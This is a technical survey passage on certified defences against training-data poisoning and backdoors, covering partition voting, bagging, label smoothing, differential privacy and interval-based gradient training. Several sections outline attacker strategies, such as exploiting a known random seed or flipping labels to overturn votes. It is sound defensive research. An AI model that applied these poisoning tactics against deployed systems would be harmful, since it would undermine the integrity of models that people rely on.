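Suppose 100 models classify a picture, with 40 votes for "ship", 30 for "truck", 15 for "plane" and 15 for "bird". If ties go to "ship", an ordinary vote has a radius of 5. A run-off between "ship" and "truck" also counts the 30 models that voted for "plane" or "bird". If 20 of them rank "ship" above "truck", "ship" wins by 60 to 40 and can withstand 10 changes in the second round.

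The certificate also has to cover two other attacks:

- The adversary can knock "ship" out in the first round, but only by putting two other classes ahead of it. The cheapest way is to move 13 votes from "ship" to "plane", which leaves "truck" with 30, "plane" with 28 and "ship" with 27.
- They can get "plane" into the second round instead of "truck" and then make it beat "ship". If "ship" would win that contest by 70 to 30, this takes at least 21 changes.

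The overall radius is the smallest of the numbers for these attacks, which is ten here. With only two classes, as in the spam filter, the second round repeats the first, so the method brings no improvement.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each model trains on 1/250 of the images, with figures from Wang and colleagues and from Rezaei and colleagues.

| Method | Models | 10 changes | 20 changes | 40 changes | 50 changes |
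|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 250 | 44.3% | 34.0% | 19.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite Aggregation | 4,000 | 46.5% | 37.6% | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 4,000 | 48.3% | 40.7% | 26.4% | 20.5% |

The run-off offers the better trade-off because it needs no extra training. Rezaei and colleagues trained the 250 separate models in about three hours on one graphics card, compared with 47 hours for the 4,000 models of Finite Aggregation. The run-off can also beat Finite Aggregation at large tampering budgets. However, it slightly lowers accuracy on clean data, because models that classify a particular image poorly now influence the result.

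Rezaei and colleagues report much larger gains, of up to 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation, from a third method that trains several models on each part, averages their scores and then holds a run-off. The largest gain needs some caution because on CIFAR-10, with 50 parts and 20 changes, certified accuracy was 27.5% with 16 models per part and 47.6% with 32. In all their other settings, doubling the number of models per part changed the result by less than half a point.

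### Counting the flips each model withstands

All these certificates assume that one well-chosen change to the training data is enough to control a model's vote. This is plausible for a model trained on 20 images, but very pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnsembleCert, which replaces this assumption with the number of label flips each model can withstand, computed from the mathematics of its training.

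Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 for "spam", with ties going to "spam". The adversary has to switch three models, so the old count gives a radius of 2. Suppose also that switching the seven "spam" models would take 12, 15, 20, 22, 30, 31 and 40 flips. Switching the three that need the fewest takes 12 + 15 + 20 = 47 flips, so the radius is 46.

With more than two classes, the adversary can move a model's vote from the winner to the rival, which narrows the gap by two votes, or to a third class, which narrows it by only one but may take far fewer flips. Finding the attack with the fewest flips means choosing at most one option per model so that the total closes the gap. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most value into a limited weight. Because the numbers of votes are small, a standard method solves it in time that grows only with the square of the number of models.

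Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that the rival only has to overtake the current winner. Requiring it to beat all the other classes too would make the problem much harder, and is unnecessary because if a third class comes out on top while the adversary is helping the rival, the prediction has changed anyway. It is therefore enough to find the least tampering each class needs to overtake the current winner and take the smallest result.

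On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 label flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. Each of the 1,000 models had only 50 labels, so a single flip is often enough to change a model's vote, and the old and new counts agree. On MNIST, the certificate covered 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

These numbers do not exceed the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi certified on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts. The median that Mohgaonkar and colleagues report is also more generous because it covers only the test images that the vote classifies correctly. They used a different type of model, equivalent to an infinitely wide neural network, with a strong penalty that makes it respond weakly to individual labels. With a weak penalty, more parts increased the radius. The result therefore shows that heavy partitioning can reduce the radius when the model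 is already hard to poison, but not that ten parts are better in general.

For some of these models, the best number of parts may be one. On MNIST 1 against 7, a single model trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of almost 80% after as many flips as reduced the best ensemble's to zero. But exact flip counts exist only for special kinds of models and do not cover inserted examples, while the original count works for any model and any change to the data.

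### Examples linked in a graph

The vote's guarantee holds even if the training examples are not independent. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this to extend the method to graphs, such as papers linked by citations. A graph neural network classifies each paper by its text and the papers it is linked to, so a false link can affect many predictions.

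Gosch and colleagues assume that the texts are genuine and that the adversary can flip labels and add or remove links. They assign each label to a part by hashing the text of its paper, and each link by hashing the texts of the two papers it connects. Each label flip or link change then affects only one part. The formula for the radius stays the same, with flips and link changes counted together.

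Voting is difficult to apply to graphs because they often have few labels and links to divide among the parts. With 281 parts, Cora-ML, a standard data set of linked papers, has only about four labels per part for seven classes. With just 80 parts, the vote's accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single network trained on everything. When the links are split into more than 50 parts, almost no papers within a part remain connected. A model that ignores links is then about as accurate, and tampering with links cannot affect it. A certificate against such tampering is therefore useful only if its certified accuracy is higher than that model's accuracy.

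Gosch and colleagues fill in missing labels and links within each part. They first spread the known labels along the links, then train a network on the result and add its most confident predictions as further labels. They also link papers that a first network confidently places in the same class. The added labels and links may be wrong, which can reduce accuracy, but they do not weaken the certificate because each part uses only its own data and the trusted texts. Accuracy on clean data typically rose to between 70% and 80%, and certified accuracy fell much more slowly as the budget grew.

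The method relies on linked papers usually being in the same class. Creating links also takes too much computation for the largest graphs, but the version for flipped labels can handle them.

### How much tampering could any method tolerate?

Partition voting trades data per model for the number of models, and it is natural to ask whether some other method could avoid this trade. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that none can do so by more than a constant factor. For a test case x, let s(x) be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner classifies x correctly with a set probability, such as 90%. They propose that, with n training examples, no learner can tolerate more than about

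$$C\cdot\frac{n}{s(x)}$$

inserted or deleted examples on that case, for some constant C.

If this is true, voting is close to optimal. The provider can divide the n examples into n/s parts of s examples each. If 90% of the models are right and the other 10% all vote for the same wrong class, the radius is 40% of n/s. Tolerating more tampering would then require learners that need less data.

The example of 100 equally common newsletters fits the conjecture well. A learner that must memorise their labels needs about 230 messages for a 90% chance of seeing a given newsletter at least once. For 10,000 messages, n/s is about 43, and the adversary needed 51 flips.

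Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for such memorisation tasks, in which an adversary can defeat any learner by tampering with a share of the data of order 1/m, where m is the number of different inputs. They also prove it for tasks in which the learner is told which inputs belong together and only has to match each group with its class name. Both proofs exclude learners that ignore the training labels, since poisoning cannot affect a learner that always answers "spam", for example.

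Their more general argument concerns two possible worlds with different correct answers on x. Let δ be the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two worlds. Telling the worlds apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ examples, and an adversary can make one look exactly like the other by changing, on average, a share δ of the data. The conjectured inverse relationship follows if 1/δ examples are also enough to tell the worlds apart.

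The conjecture as stated fails when labels are noisy, because no constant C can cover every case. Suppose that 51% of customers consider a newsletter spam, and the learner has to identify the majority view. It needs about 4,100 verdicts to be right 90% of the time, so with a million verdicts, n/s is about 244. But the count will be close to 510,000 against 490,000, so an adversary has to flip about 10,000 verdicts to reverse a simple majority. This is 41 times n/s, and the ratio grows without limit as the split gets closer to even. Wang and colleagues' proof for classes with normal distributions has a similar gap, because it gives only a minimum for the data needed. Suya and colleagues mention only the other two settings as rigorously proven.

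Partition voting is also far from optimal for this coin. Splitting the million verdicts into 244 parts gives about 220 correct models and 24 wrong ones, so the radius is about 98. Counting all the verdicts together tolerates 100 times as much tampering.

The conjecture has been more useful as practical advice. Wang and colleagues used data augmentation, a standard technique that trains models on altered copies of each image as well as the originals. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed only half as much data for the same accuracy. The data could therefore be split into twice as many parts, and the vote tolerated about twice as many changes at a similar certified accuracy. On a set of German traffic signs, the number of changes tolerated more than tripled. These gains follow from the formula for the radius, so they would have occurred whether or not the conjecture is true.

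A more direct test of the idea compared partition voting with classifiers that copy the labels of the most similar training images. These classifiers had tolerated far more tampering than partition voting, at least when low accuracy was acceptable. If voting is nearly optimal, such a defence must contain a learner that needs unusually little data. Wang and colleagues built a simple learner on the same measure of similarity and used it for the individual models, which made the vote about as resilient as the similarity-based classifiers.

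Even where the conjecture holds, it applies only to targeted attacks, so it can overestimate the threat to overall accuracy, as Suya and colleagues point out.

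## Guarantees from randomised training

In a partition vote, a hash function decides which examples each model gets. Random choices during training can also keep a few tampered examples from deciding the outcome. When training is random, the same data can lead to many different classifiers. Write p_c(S) for the probability that a classifier trained on S gives a particular message the label c. Suppose no tampering within the budget can change any of these probabilities by more than β. The most probable label a then stays ahead of every rival b if

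$$p_a(S) - p_b(S) > 2\beta$$

because at worst a loses β and b gains β. A provider that always answers with the most probable label can certify its answer this way for any kind of model. It only has to show that two data sets that differ in k examples lead to similar distributions over classifiers.

### Random subsamples

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains many classifiers on random subsamples of the data and combines their predictions by voting. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) worked out how much tampering such a vote can withstand. Each subsample consists of s examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n in the training data.

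Suppose the adversary replaces k examples. One draw misses all of them with probability 1 − k/n, so the whole subsample misses them with probability (1 − k/n)^s. Now imagine drawing the same positions from the clean sample and the received sample. Unless a draw hits a replaced example, the two subsamples are identical and so are the resulting classifiers. Therefore

$$\beta = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^{s}$$

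Suppose the provider has 10,000 messages, draws subsamples of 100, and 90% of the classifiers flag a certain message. The lead is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With 50 replaced messages, β is 0.394 and the vote is safe, because 2β = 0.788 is less than the lead. With 51, 2β is just over 0.8, so the certified radius is 50.

Insertions and deletions do less damage than replacements. If the adversary only inserts messages, a subsample that misses all of them has the same distribution as a subsample of the clean data. This gives the condition (1 + k/n)^s − 1 < 0.8, which holds for up to 58 insertions. A similar argument allows up to 159 deletions. Jia and colleagues prove that these limits are the largest that can be certified from the vote shares alone, because with any larger budget the leading class would lose its lead for some learner with the same vote shares.

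With 100 separate parts of 100 messages each and the same 90 to 10 vote, the partition certificate covers only 20 replacements, or 40 insertions or deletions, because every change could reach a different model. In bagging, several tampered messages often fall in the same subsample, where together they can change only one vote.

Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 MNIST images each and certified an accuracy of 91.1% against 100 tampered training images. On the task of telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, with 50 images per classifier, they certified 96.95% against 50 tampered images. Training each classifier on a larger subsample makes it more accurate, but the subsample is also more likely to contain a tampered image.

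Partition votes do better than bagging on CIFAR-10, even though the formula favours bagging. Wang and colleagues put bagging's certified accuracy below 40% for 10 tampered images and below 25% for 20, compared with 46% and 34% for partition votes. The experiments used different networks, and the provider has to estimate the vote shares, which reduces bagging's theoretical advantage.

All these certificates let the adversary prepare a different attack for each test case. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead computes how many predictions a single attack can change, which comes closer to ordinary risk. The difference can be small. Wang and colleagues found that counting this way raised the guaranteed accuracy against one change from 67.9% to 68.8% for a partition vote with 50 parts on CIFAR-10.

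### Randomly flipped labels

If the adversary can only flip labels, the learner can reduce the effect of the tampering by randomly flipping labels itself. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) flip each training label with probability q, train a classifier on the result, and predict the label that is most probable over the random flips. This adapts randomised smoothing, which adds noise to test inputs to protect against inputs altered to fool the classifier.

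After the random flips, a label that the adversary left alone has the same distribution as before. A label they flipped comes out as "spam" with probability q instead of 1 − q, or the reverse. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, adds up over independent labels. For k tampered labels, it is

$$k\,(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With two classes, an answer with a vote share of p cannot change as long as this is at most −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). Solving for k gives

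$$k \le \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

This formula requires near-unanimous votes. With q = 10%, a vote share of 99% does not certify even one flip, and 99.9% certifies only one. With q = 0.01%, certifying 23 flips requires a dissenting share below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴, which no feasible number of training runs could establish.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the training runs by using a learner simple enough to analyse exactly. It fits a linear function to the labels by least squares, with 1 for spam and 0 for not spam, and flags a message if the function's value is at least ½. For a given test message, this value is a weighted sum of the training labels:

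$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, y_i$$

The weights α_i depend on the texts but not on the labels. Write ỹ_i for the labels after the random flips. For any t > 0, the quantity exp(t(½ − Σα_iỹ_i)) is at least 1 whenever the filter lets the message through. The probability of letting it through is therefore at most the average of this quantity, which is a product because the flips are independent:

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_i \alpha_i \tilde y_i < \tfrac12\Big] \;\le\; e^{t/2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\alpha_i \tilde y_i}\big]$$

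Each factor has a simple formula, and a computer quickly finds the t that gives the lowest bound. The final algorithm uses no random numbers, and its certificates hold with certainty.

For example, suppose the sample contains 100 copies of a newsletter, all labelled "spam", and the filter flags the newsletter if at least half of its labels are "spam". With q = 10%, the bound on the probability of letting it through is e⁻⁵¹, and the certificate covers 14 flips. With q = 1%, the certificate covers 17, and the number stays below 25 however small q is, but the adversary would actually need 51 flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a more exact calculation that certifies about twice as many flips for a given vote share, but it can take a lot of computation.

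The smoothed classifier still does much better than an undefended network. On Dogfish, simple attacks that flipped at most 23 labels, 1.3% of the total, could change the undefended network's answer on more than 99% of the test images. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of flips. On MNIST 1 against 7, Rosenfeld (2020) reports in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* a certified accuracy of 75% with 4% of the labels flipped, a level at which the undefended network did worse than guessing. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean data somewhat, for example from 99.1% to 94.5%.

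On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell to 50% at 175 label flips. For the partition vote of Levine and Feizi, which also used features learned without labels, it fell to 50% at 392. However, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that partitioning didn't improve the smoothed classifier. One smoothed linear classifier trained on all of CIFAR-10 had higher certified accuracy than a vote among several such classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the data.

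The deterministic certificate works only for linear classifiers fitted by least squares, on features the adversary cannot influence. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest it also covers clean-label attacks, since an image whose features don't match its label is like an image with the wrong label. Their proof does not support this, because altering one training image can change the weights α_i of all the others.

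Smoothing can in principle cover altered images if the learner randomises the pixels as well as the labels, but the certificate then counts altered values rather than altered images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a label, so covering 50 images means certifying 39,250 values. When Jia and colleagues tested this approach on distinguishing 1s from 7s in MNIST, its certified accuracy at 50 tampered images was zero.

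### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a standard for protecting the people whose records are in a data set. It limits how much any one record can affect the result, which also limits what an adversary can achieve by changing a few. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses differential privacy to derive a bound on the damage from poisoning.

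A random learner A is ε-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any set C of classifiers,

$$\Pr[A(S') \in C] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S)\in C]$$

An adversary who changes k examples can do so one at a time, and each step multiplies the probability by at most e^ε. After k steps, the factor is at most e^(kε). Now let C be the set of classifiers that get a particular message wrong. The probability of an error on that message grows by at most the same factor, and averaging over all messages gives

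$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(A(S'))] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(A(S))]$$

where the expectation is over the randomness in training. Ma and colleagues prove this for any loss that is never negative.

With ε = 0.1 and a clean risk of 5%, the bound grows quickly:

| Changed examples k | Factor e^(kε) | Bound on expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.65 | 8.2% |
| 10 | 2.72 | 13.6% |
| 20 | 7.39 | 36.9% |
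| 30 | 20.1 | over 100%, so no information |

When applied to accuracy instead of error, the same inequality guarantees an accuracy of at least 4.7% at k = 30, which is of little use.

The provider trains one classifier and needs neither votes nor per-case certificates. Because the factor applies to each message separately, the bound also holds for targeted risk. However, the bound holds only on average over the random noise, so a single training run can turn out worse.

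The smaller ε can be, the more useful the bound is. The exponentially weighted learner for targeted attacks is differentially private with ε = 2t/n, about 0.0005 in the example with a million messages, so 100 changes multiplied the error by only 1.054. Neural networks usually need a much larger ε to be accurate. Jia and colleagues trained private networks with ε = 0.3 to distinguish 1s from 7s in MNIST and found a certified accuracy of zero at 50 tampered images. This follows from the formula, because 50 changes at that ε give a factor of e¹⁵, or more than three million.

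Many practical methods satisfy only a weaker definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The bound on expected risk then grows by

$$\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

For ε = 0.1, k = 5 and δ = 0.00001, this is only about 0.006 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on private learners. On a data set of 1,598 wines, with ε = 1, changing 100 records pushed the predicted quality of a poor wine well towards a high rating. This is consistent with the bound, whose factor for 100 changed records is e¹⁰⁰. Across their experiments, the attacks did less damage than the bound permits. The attacks may be too weak, or the bound may be too loose because it doesn't take into account how the particular learner works.

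### Tighter certificates for noisy training

A single ε is a crude summary of how a random learner behaves. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces it with the whole curve that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. The paper applies this to DP-SGD, the usual way to train neural networks privately. In each step, DP-SGD does the following:

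1. Include each training example in the batch with probability γ, independently of the others.
2. Shorten any example's gradient that is longer than a set limit.
3. Add up the gradients, add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ times the limit, and update the weights.

An adversary who inserts or deletes k examples can shift the sum by at most k times the limit, and usually by much less because few of these examples are in the batch. The paper computes a separate curve for each split of the budget, such as three insertions and two deletions, and takes the worst result. This gives a stronger certificate than treating all splits alike, and no analysis that uses only the vote shares can give a stronger one. According to the paper, an earlier analysis did not account for the possible shift growing with the budget.

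When σ/γ is large, the noise behaves almost as if every example were in every batch and the standard deviation were σ/γ. For two classes and T training steps, this gives roughly

$$k < \frac{\sigma}{\gamma\sqrt{T}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 5, γ = 1%, 800 steps and a vote share of 90%, the certificate covers about 22 insertions or deletions. Four times as many steps would halve this number.

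The same method can cover backdoors if the provider also adds noise to each test input. The paper combines the training and testing curves into one certificate against an adversary who tampers with the training data and slightly alters the test input. The provider has to train many private networks to estimate the vote shares, and the noise lowers their accuracy.

The calculation relies on the software drawing batches exactly as described. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) points out that most implementations shuffle the data and cut it into batches, but report privacy as if they had included each example in each batch independently. A poisoning certificate based on such a figure may overstate the classifier's resilience.

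*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends privacy-based certificates to systems that learn to act from recorded experience. It certifies both single actions and the learned strategy as a whole against tampering with individual steps or entire recorded episodes.

### The price of estimating votes

Certificates for partition votes and smoothed least-squares classifiers hold with certainty, but bagging certificates can be wrong by chance because they rely on estimated vote shares. Training a classifier on each of the n^s possible subsamples is infeasible, so the provider trains perhaps 1,000 and estimates the shares from those.

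If 900 of 1,000 classifiers flag a message, the true share that would flag it is at least about 87%, with 99.9% confidence. In the example with 10,000 messages, the certified radius then falls from 50 to 45. Jia and colleagues require 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 of their test certificates are right, so each may fail with a probability of at most one in ten million. This lowers the guaranteed share to about 84% and the radius to 41. If no label is clearly ahead in the estimate, their algorithm gives no answer.

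Wang and colleagues object that an online service classifies an unlimited number of cases, so the chance of at least one false certificate keeps growing. But a provider may not need every certificate to be right. If each has 99.9% confidence, at most one in 1,000 is wrong on average, no matter how many the provider issues. These errors may cluster, because all the certificates depend on the same 1,000 classifiers.

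The privacy factor e^(kε) comes from a theorem and involves no sampling, but it multiplies the clean risk, which a provider with only the received sample does not know. The bound is therefore most useful for planning.

### If the adversary knows the random numbers

Software usually produces its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. With bagging, an adversary who has the seed before tampering knows which messages each classifier will train on. With 1,000 subsamples of 100 from 10,000 messages, each message is drawn ten times on average, but some are drawn 20 times or more. The 50 most frequently drawn messages appear in the training data of about 640 classifiers, which is more than enough to overturn a vote of 900 to 100, whereas 50 messages chosen without the seed appear in the training data of about 394.

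The theorem about bagging still holds, because it concerns the vote over all possible subsamples, which does not depend on any seed. But the estimate fails, because the 1,000 subsamples are no longer a fair sample once the adversary has adapted the data to them. The provider can prevent this by choosing the seed after the data are final. Making the subsampling deterministic also works, because the certificate then no longer relies on secrecy. Chen and colleagues do this with a hash function that limits how many classifiers each example can reach.

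The guarantee for private learners holds only if the random seed that generates their noise stays secret, whereas smoothed least-squares classifiers have no seed. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise itself. Some private learners train normally and then add noise to the finished model. An attacker who knows that noise can allow for it and attack the ordinary learner underneath, so the factor e^(kε) no longer limits the damage.

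A provider could restore the guarantee by comparing the probability of the answer "spam" with a single random number, as in the theory of targeted attacks. But computing that probability requires training many models, so the provider loses the advantage of training only one.

Keeping the seed secret is not enough if the random number generator is bad. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered one bit in every 64 that a common generator produced. Certificates from randomised smoothing of test inputs then misstated the true robustness by a factor of up to 81, and the standard statistical tests for randomness did not detect the change. Dahiya et al. did not test poisoning certificates, but they argue that similar attacks could work against differential privacy.

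## Bounding every possible training run

Voting, filtering and adding noise all change how the provider trains its spam filter. A provider that wants to keep its existing training program can instead work out which spam filters the program could produce from tampered data.

Training adjusts a set of numbers called parameters, such as the weights of the 50 words. Write M(S) for the parameters that the program produces from the sample S, and suppose that a region Θ contains M(S′) for every S′ in T_k(S). Then for any measure of harm J, such as the number of errors on a set of test messages,

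$$\max_{S'\in T_k(S)} J(M(S')) \;\le\; \max_{\theta\in\Theta} J(\theta)$$

The left side ranges over an enormous number of samples, but the right side involves only one region. The certificate is sound if Θ contains all the parameters the adversary can reach. If Θ also contains parameters that no tampering can produce, the certificate may overstate the harm.

### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies a message by applying a series of tests, such as whether it contains the word "invoice". At each step in building the tree, the learning algorithm picks the test that best separates spam from other mail. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) presented Antidote, a tool that checks whether malicious training examples could have changed a tree's classification.

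Antidote considers every sample that could remain after removing up to k examples from the one received. It calculates with ranges instead of listing these samples. Suppose 100 training messages reach a certain point in the tree, 70 of them are spam, and up to five may be malicious. Without the malicious ones, the share of spam is between 65/95 and 70/95, or 68% to 74%, so the majority label there is still "spam". If more than one question could score best, Antidote follows all of them.

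The tool verified predictions on real data sets with too many possible samples to try each one. As far as Drews and colleagues know, this was the first such verification for any kind of machine learning model.

### Gradient descent with intervals

Neural networks have no such questions to count. They usually learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps. Each step takes a batch of b examples, computes the gradient g_i of the loss on each, and moves the parameters against the average gradient, at a learning rate α:

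$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\alpha}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i$$

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training, which keeps an interval for each parameter instead of a single value. The interval contains every value the parameter could have reached under tampering. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to deletions and added tighter ways to bound the parameters.

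At the start, each interval contains only the parameter's starting value. If the adversary can alter up to k examples within set limits, each training step then works as follows:

1. For each example in the batch, find a lower bound and an upper bound on its gradient, g_i^L and g_i^U, that hold for all parameter values in the current intervals.
2. Do the same while also allowing any permitted change to the example. Call these bounds g̃_i^L and g̃_i^U.
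3. Calculate how much each example's upper bound would rise if the adversary altered it, and add the k largest increases to the total:

$$\Delta^U = \frac{1}{b}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i^U + \text{sum of the } k \text{ largest } \big(\tilde g_i^U - g_i^U\big)\right]$$

4. Calculate Δ^L in the same way from the lower bounds and the k largest decreases.
5. Replace the interval from θ^L to θ^U with the interval from θ^L − αΔ^U to θ^U − αΔ^L.

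The bounds in step 1 allow for tampering in earlier batches, and those in step 2 also allow for tampering in the current one. For a neural network, the software computes both sets of bounds by passing intervals forwards and backwards through the layers, as ordinary training does with single numbers. According to Sosnin and colleagues, the whole procedure typically adds less than twice the normal training time.

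If the adversary can replace examples with anything, one extreme message can have a gradient of any size, so the learner has to clip every component of every gradient at some limit κ during training. In the worst case, the adversary then removes the k examples with the smallest upper bounds on their gradients and inserts k examples whose gradient is κ.

After training, the provider can run a test message through the filter with intervals in place of weights. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted tampering can change the prediction. To cover backdoors, the provider also replaces the test message with an interval that contains every permitted version of the trigger.

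### Two steps by hand

Suppose the sample is ten copies of a newsletter, eight labelled spam (1) and two labelled not spam (0), and the adversary may flip one label. The filter has one parameter θ, its score for the newsletter, and flags it as spam if θ is above 0.5. The loss for a label y is ½(θ − y)², so the gradient is θ − y. Training starts at θ = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.5, and every batch contains all ten copies.

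At first, the gradient is −0.5 for each of the eight spam labels and 0.5 for each of the other two, which makes −3 in total. Flipping a spam label raises the total to −2, and flipping one of the others lowers it to −4. The average gradient is therefore between −0.4 and −0.2, and the new θ is between

$$0.5 - 0.5\times(-0.2) = 0.6 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 - 0.5\times(-0.4) = 0.7$$

The adversary can reach both ends, so the interval is exact after one step.

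In the second step, θ may be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7. The gradient is between −0.4 and −0.3 for each spam label and between 0.6 and 0.7 for each of the others. The gradients sum to between −2 and −1, and one flip widens this range to between −3 and 0. The new interval for θ is 0.6 to 0.85, but the adversary can only reach values from 0.65 to 0.80.

| Step | Score without tampering | Range the adversary can reach | Computed interval |
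|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.68 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.38 to 1.19 |

After three steps, the interval still proves that the filter flags the newsletter, but after four it no longer proves this, even though flipping one label can never bring the score below 0.6.

The error comes from combining values that cannot occur together. To find the upper end of the new interval, the method updates the highest θ using the gradient at the lowest θ. In a real training run, a high θ has a high gradient, so the update lowers it. Each real step therefore halves the distance between two runs on the same data, while the interval calculation multiplies the width by 1.5. New tampering adds 0.1 in both cases. The interval grows without limit, even though the real range never gets wider than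 0.2.

A lower learning rate only delays this growth. In the same model with a learning rate of 0.02, the calculation multiplies the width from early steps by about 7 over 100 steps and by about 400 million over 1,000.

### How useful the intervals are in practice

The method also picks the k most damaging examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real adversary has to use the same k examples for all of them. Intervals also tend to widen exponentially with the number of layers, and they are especially loose for the usual loss function for problems with many classes. Sosnin and colleagues write that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than is typical.

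In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units learned to predict household electricity use from batches of 10,000 examples. The bounds on its error remained informative even when the adversary could alter every example in a batch, within a set limit. A larger network or a higher learning rate loosened the bounds. Larger batches tightened them, because the same number of tampered examples then made up a smaller share of each batch.

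For images, the training run was shorter still. They first trained a network to tell normal from abnormal retinal scans, without examples of a rare abnormality called drusen. Retraining only its last layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half showing drusen, raised accuracy on drusen from about 50% to over 80%. With 600 mislabelled drusen scans per batch, the certified accuracy fell to the accuracy of the original network, so it no longer guaranteed that the retraining had helped. The network was much more vulnerable to triggers. Changing each feature of a test image by 0.009 brought its certified accuracy below 50%, even without poisoning.

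Flipping a label loosens the bounds far more than slightly changing an input. On a simple two-dimensional data set, five flipped labels loosened the bounds about as much as 50 slightly altered inputs. The adversary can do less when labels are numerical. In an experiment that retrained part of a network that predicts a car's steering angle from camera images, how quickly the bounds loosened depended strongly on how far the adversary could move each angle.

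Sosnin and colleagues compared the interval method with the partition vote of Levine and Feizi on handwritten digits. The vote used 3,000 models and gave stronger guarantees against flipped labels in every setting they tested, but it took about 20 hours to train, while the interval method took a few seconds. The interval method could beat the smoothed linear classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues when few labels were flipped.

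### One seed and one order

The intervals describe a training run with fixed starting weights, a fixed learning rate and a fixed order of examples. If the provider trains again with another random seed, it has to compute a new certificate. Unlike in bagging or private training, the adversary may know the seed, because the calculation assumes that they know everything about the run.

A fixed order also means that a replaced message keeps its place. The certificate does not cover insertions that push later messages into other batches. Levine and Feizi's hash function solves this problem for partition votes.

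The method allows for k tampered examples in every batch, but the guarantee covers only k in total, because all of them might be in the same batch. Sosnin and colleagues point out that the provider can use a less cautious count if the adversary cannot influence the order of the examples. For example, if 100 tampered messages land at random in 100 batches, the chance that no batch contains more than six is above 99%, so a calculation with k = 6 covers all 100, though not with certainty.

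All the published results start from clean data, which a provider under attack does not have. However, as with partition votes, the provider can run the calculation on the sample it received, because k replacements are also enough to restore the clean one. If every filter in the region gives a message the same label, the tampering did not change that label. To predict how much damage a future attack could do, the provider still needs a clean sample.

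### Solving for the whole run at once

Intervals lose information at every training step because they do not record which parameter values occur together. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) instead describes each step with exact equations and uses an optimisation program to find the lowest and highest value each parameter can reach. It then starts the next step from these intervals, so some information is still lost between steps.

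Sosnin and colleagues measured how much each kind of loss matters. They trained a ten-parameter support vector machine on 128 two-dimensional points in 14 steps, allowing one flipped label. The table gives the combined width of the ten intervals at the end of training, with computing time in brackets. The linear approximation replaces the exact equations with simpler conditions that never exclude a reachable value.

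| Method | Intervals after every step | All 14 steps together |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 (2 seconds) | – |
| Linear approximation | 311.3 (66 seconds) | 207.7 (157 seconds) |
| Exact equations | 198.5 (290 seconds) | 15.3 (54 minutes) |

Exact equations for single steps removed less than half of the intervals' width. Most of the rest disappeared only when the program treated the whole run as one problem. The final intervals were exact, since each endpoint was a value produced by flipping one of the labels. But with only 128 labels to flip, training the model 128 times would give the same values.

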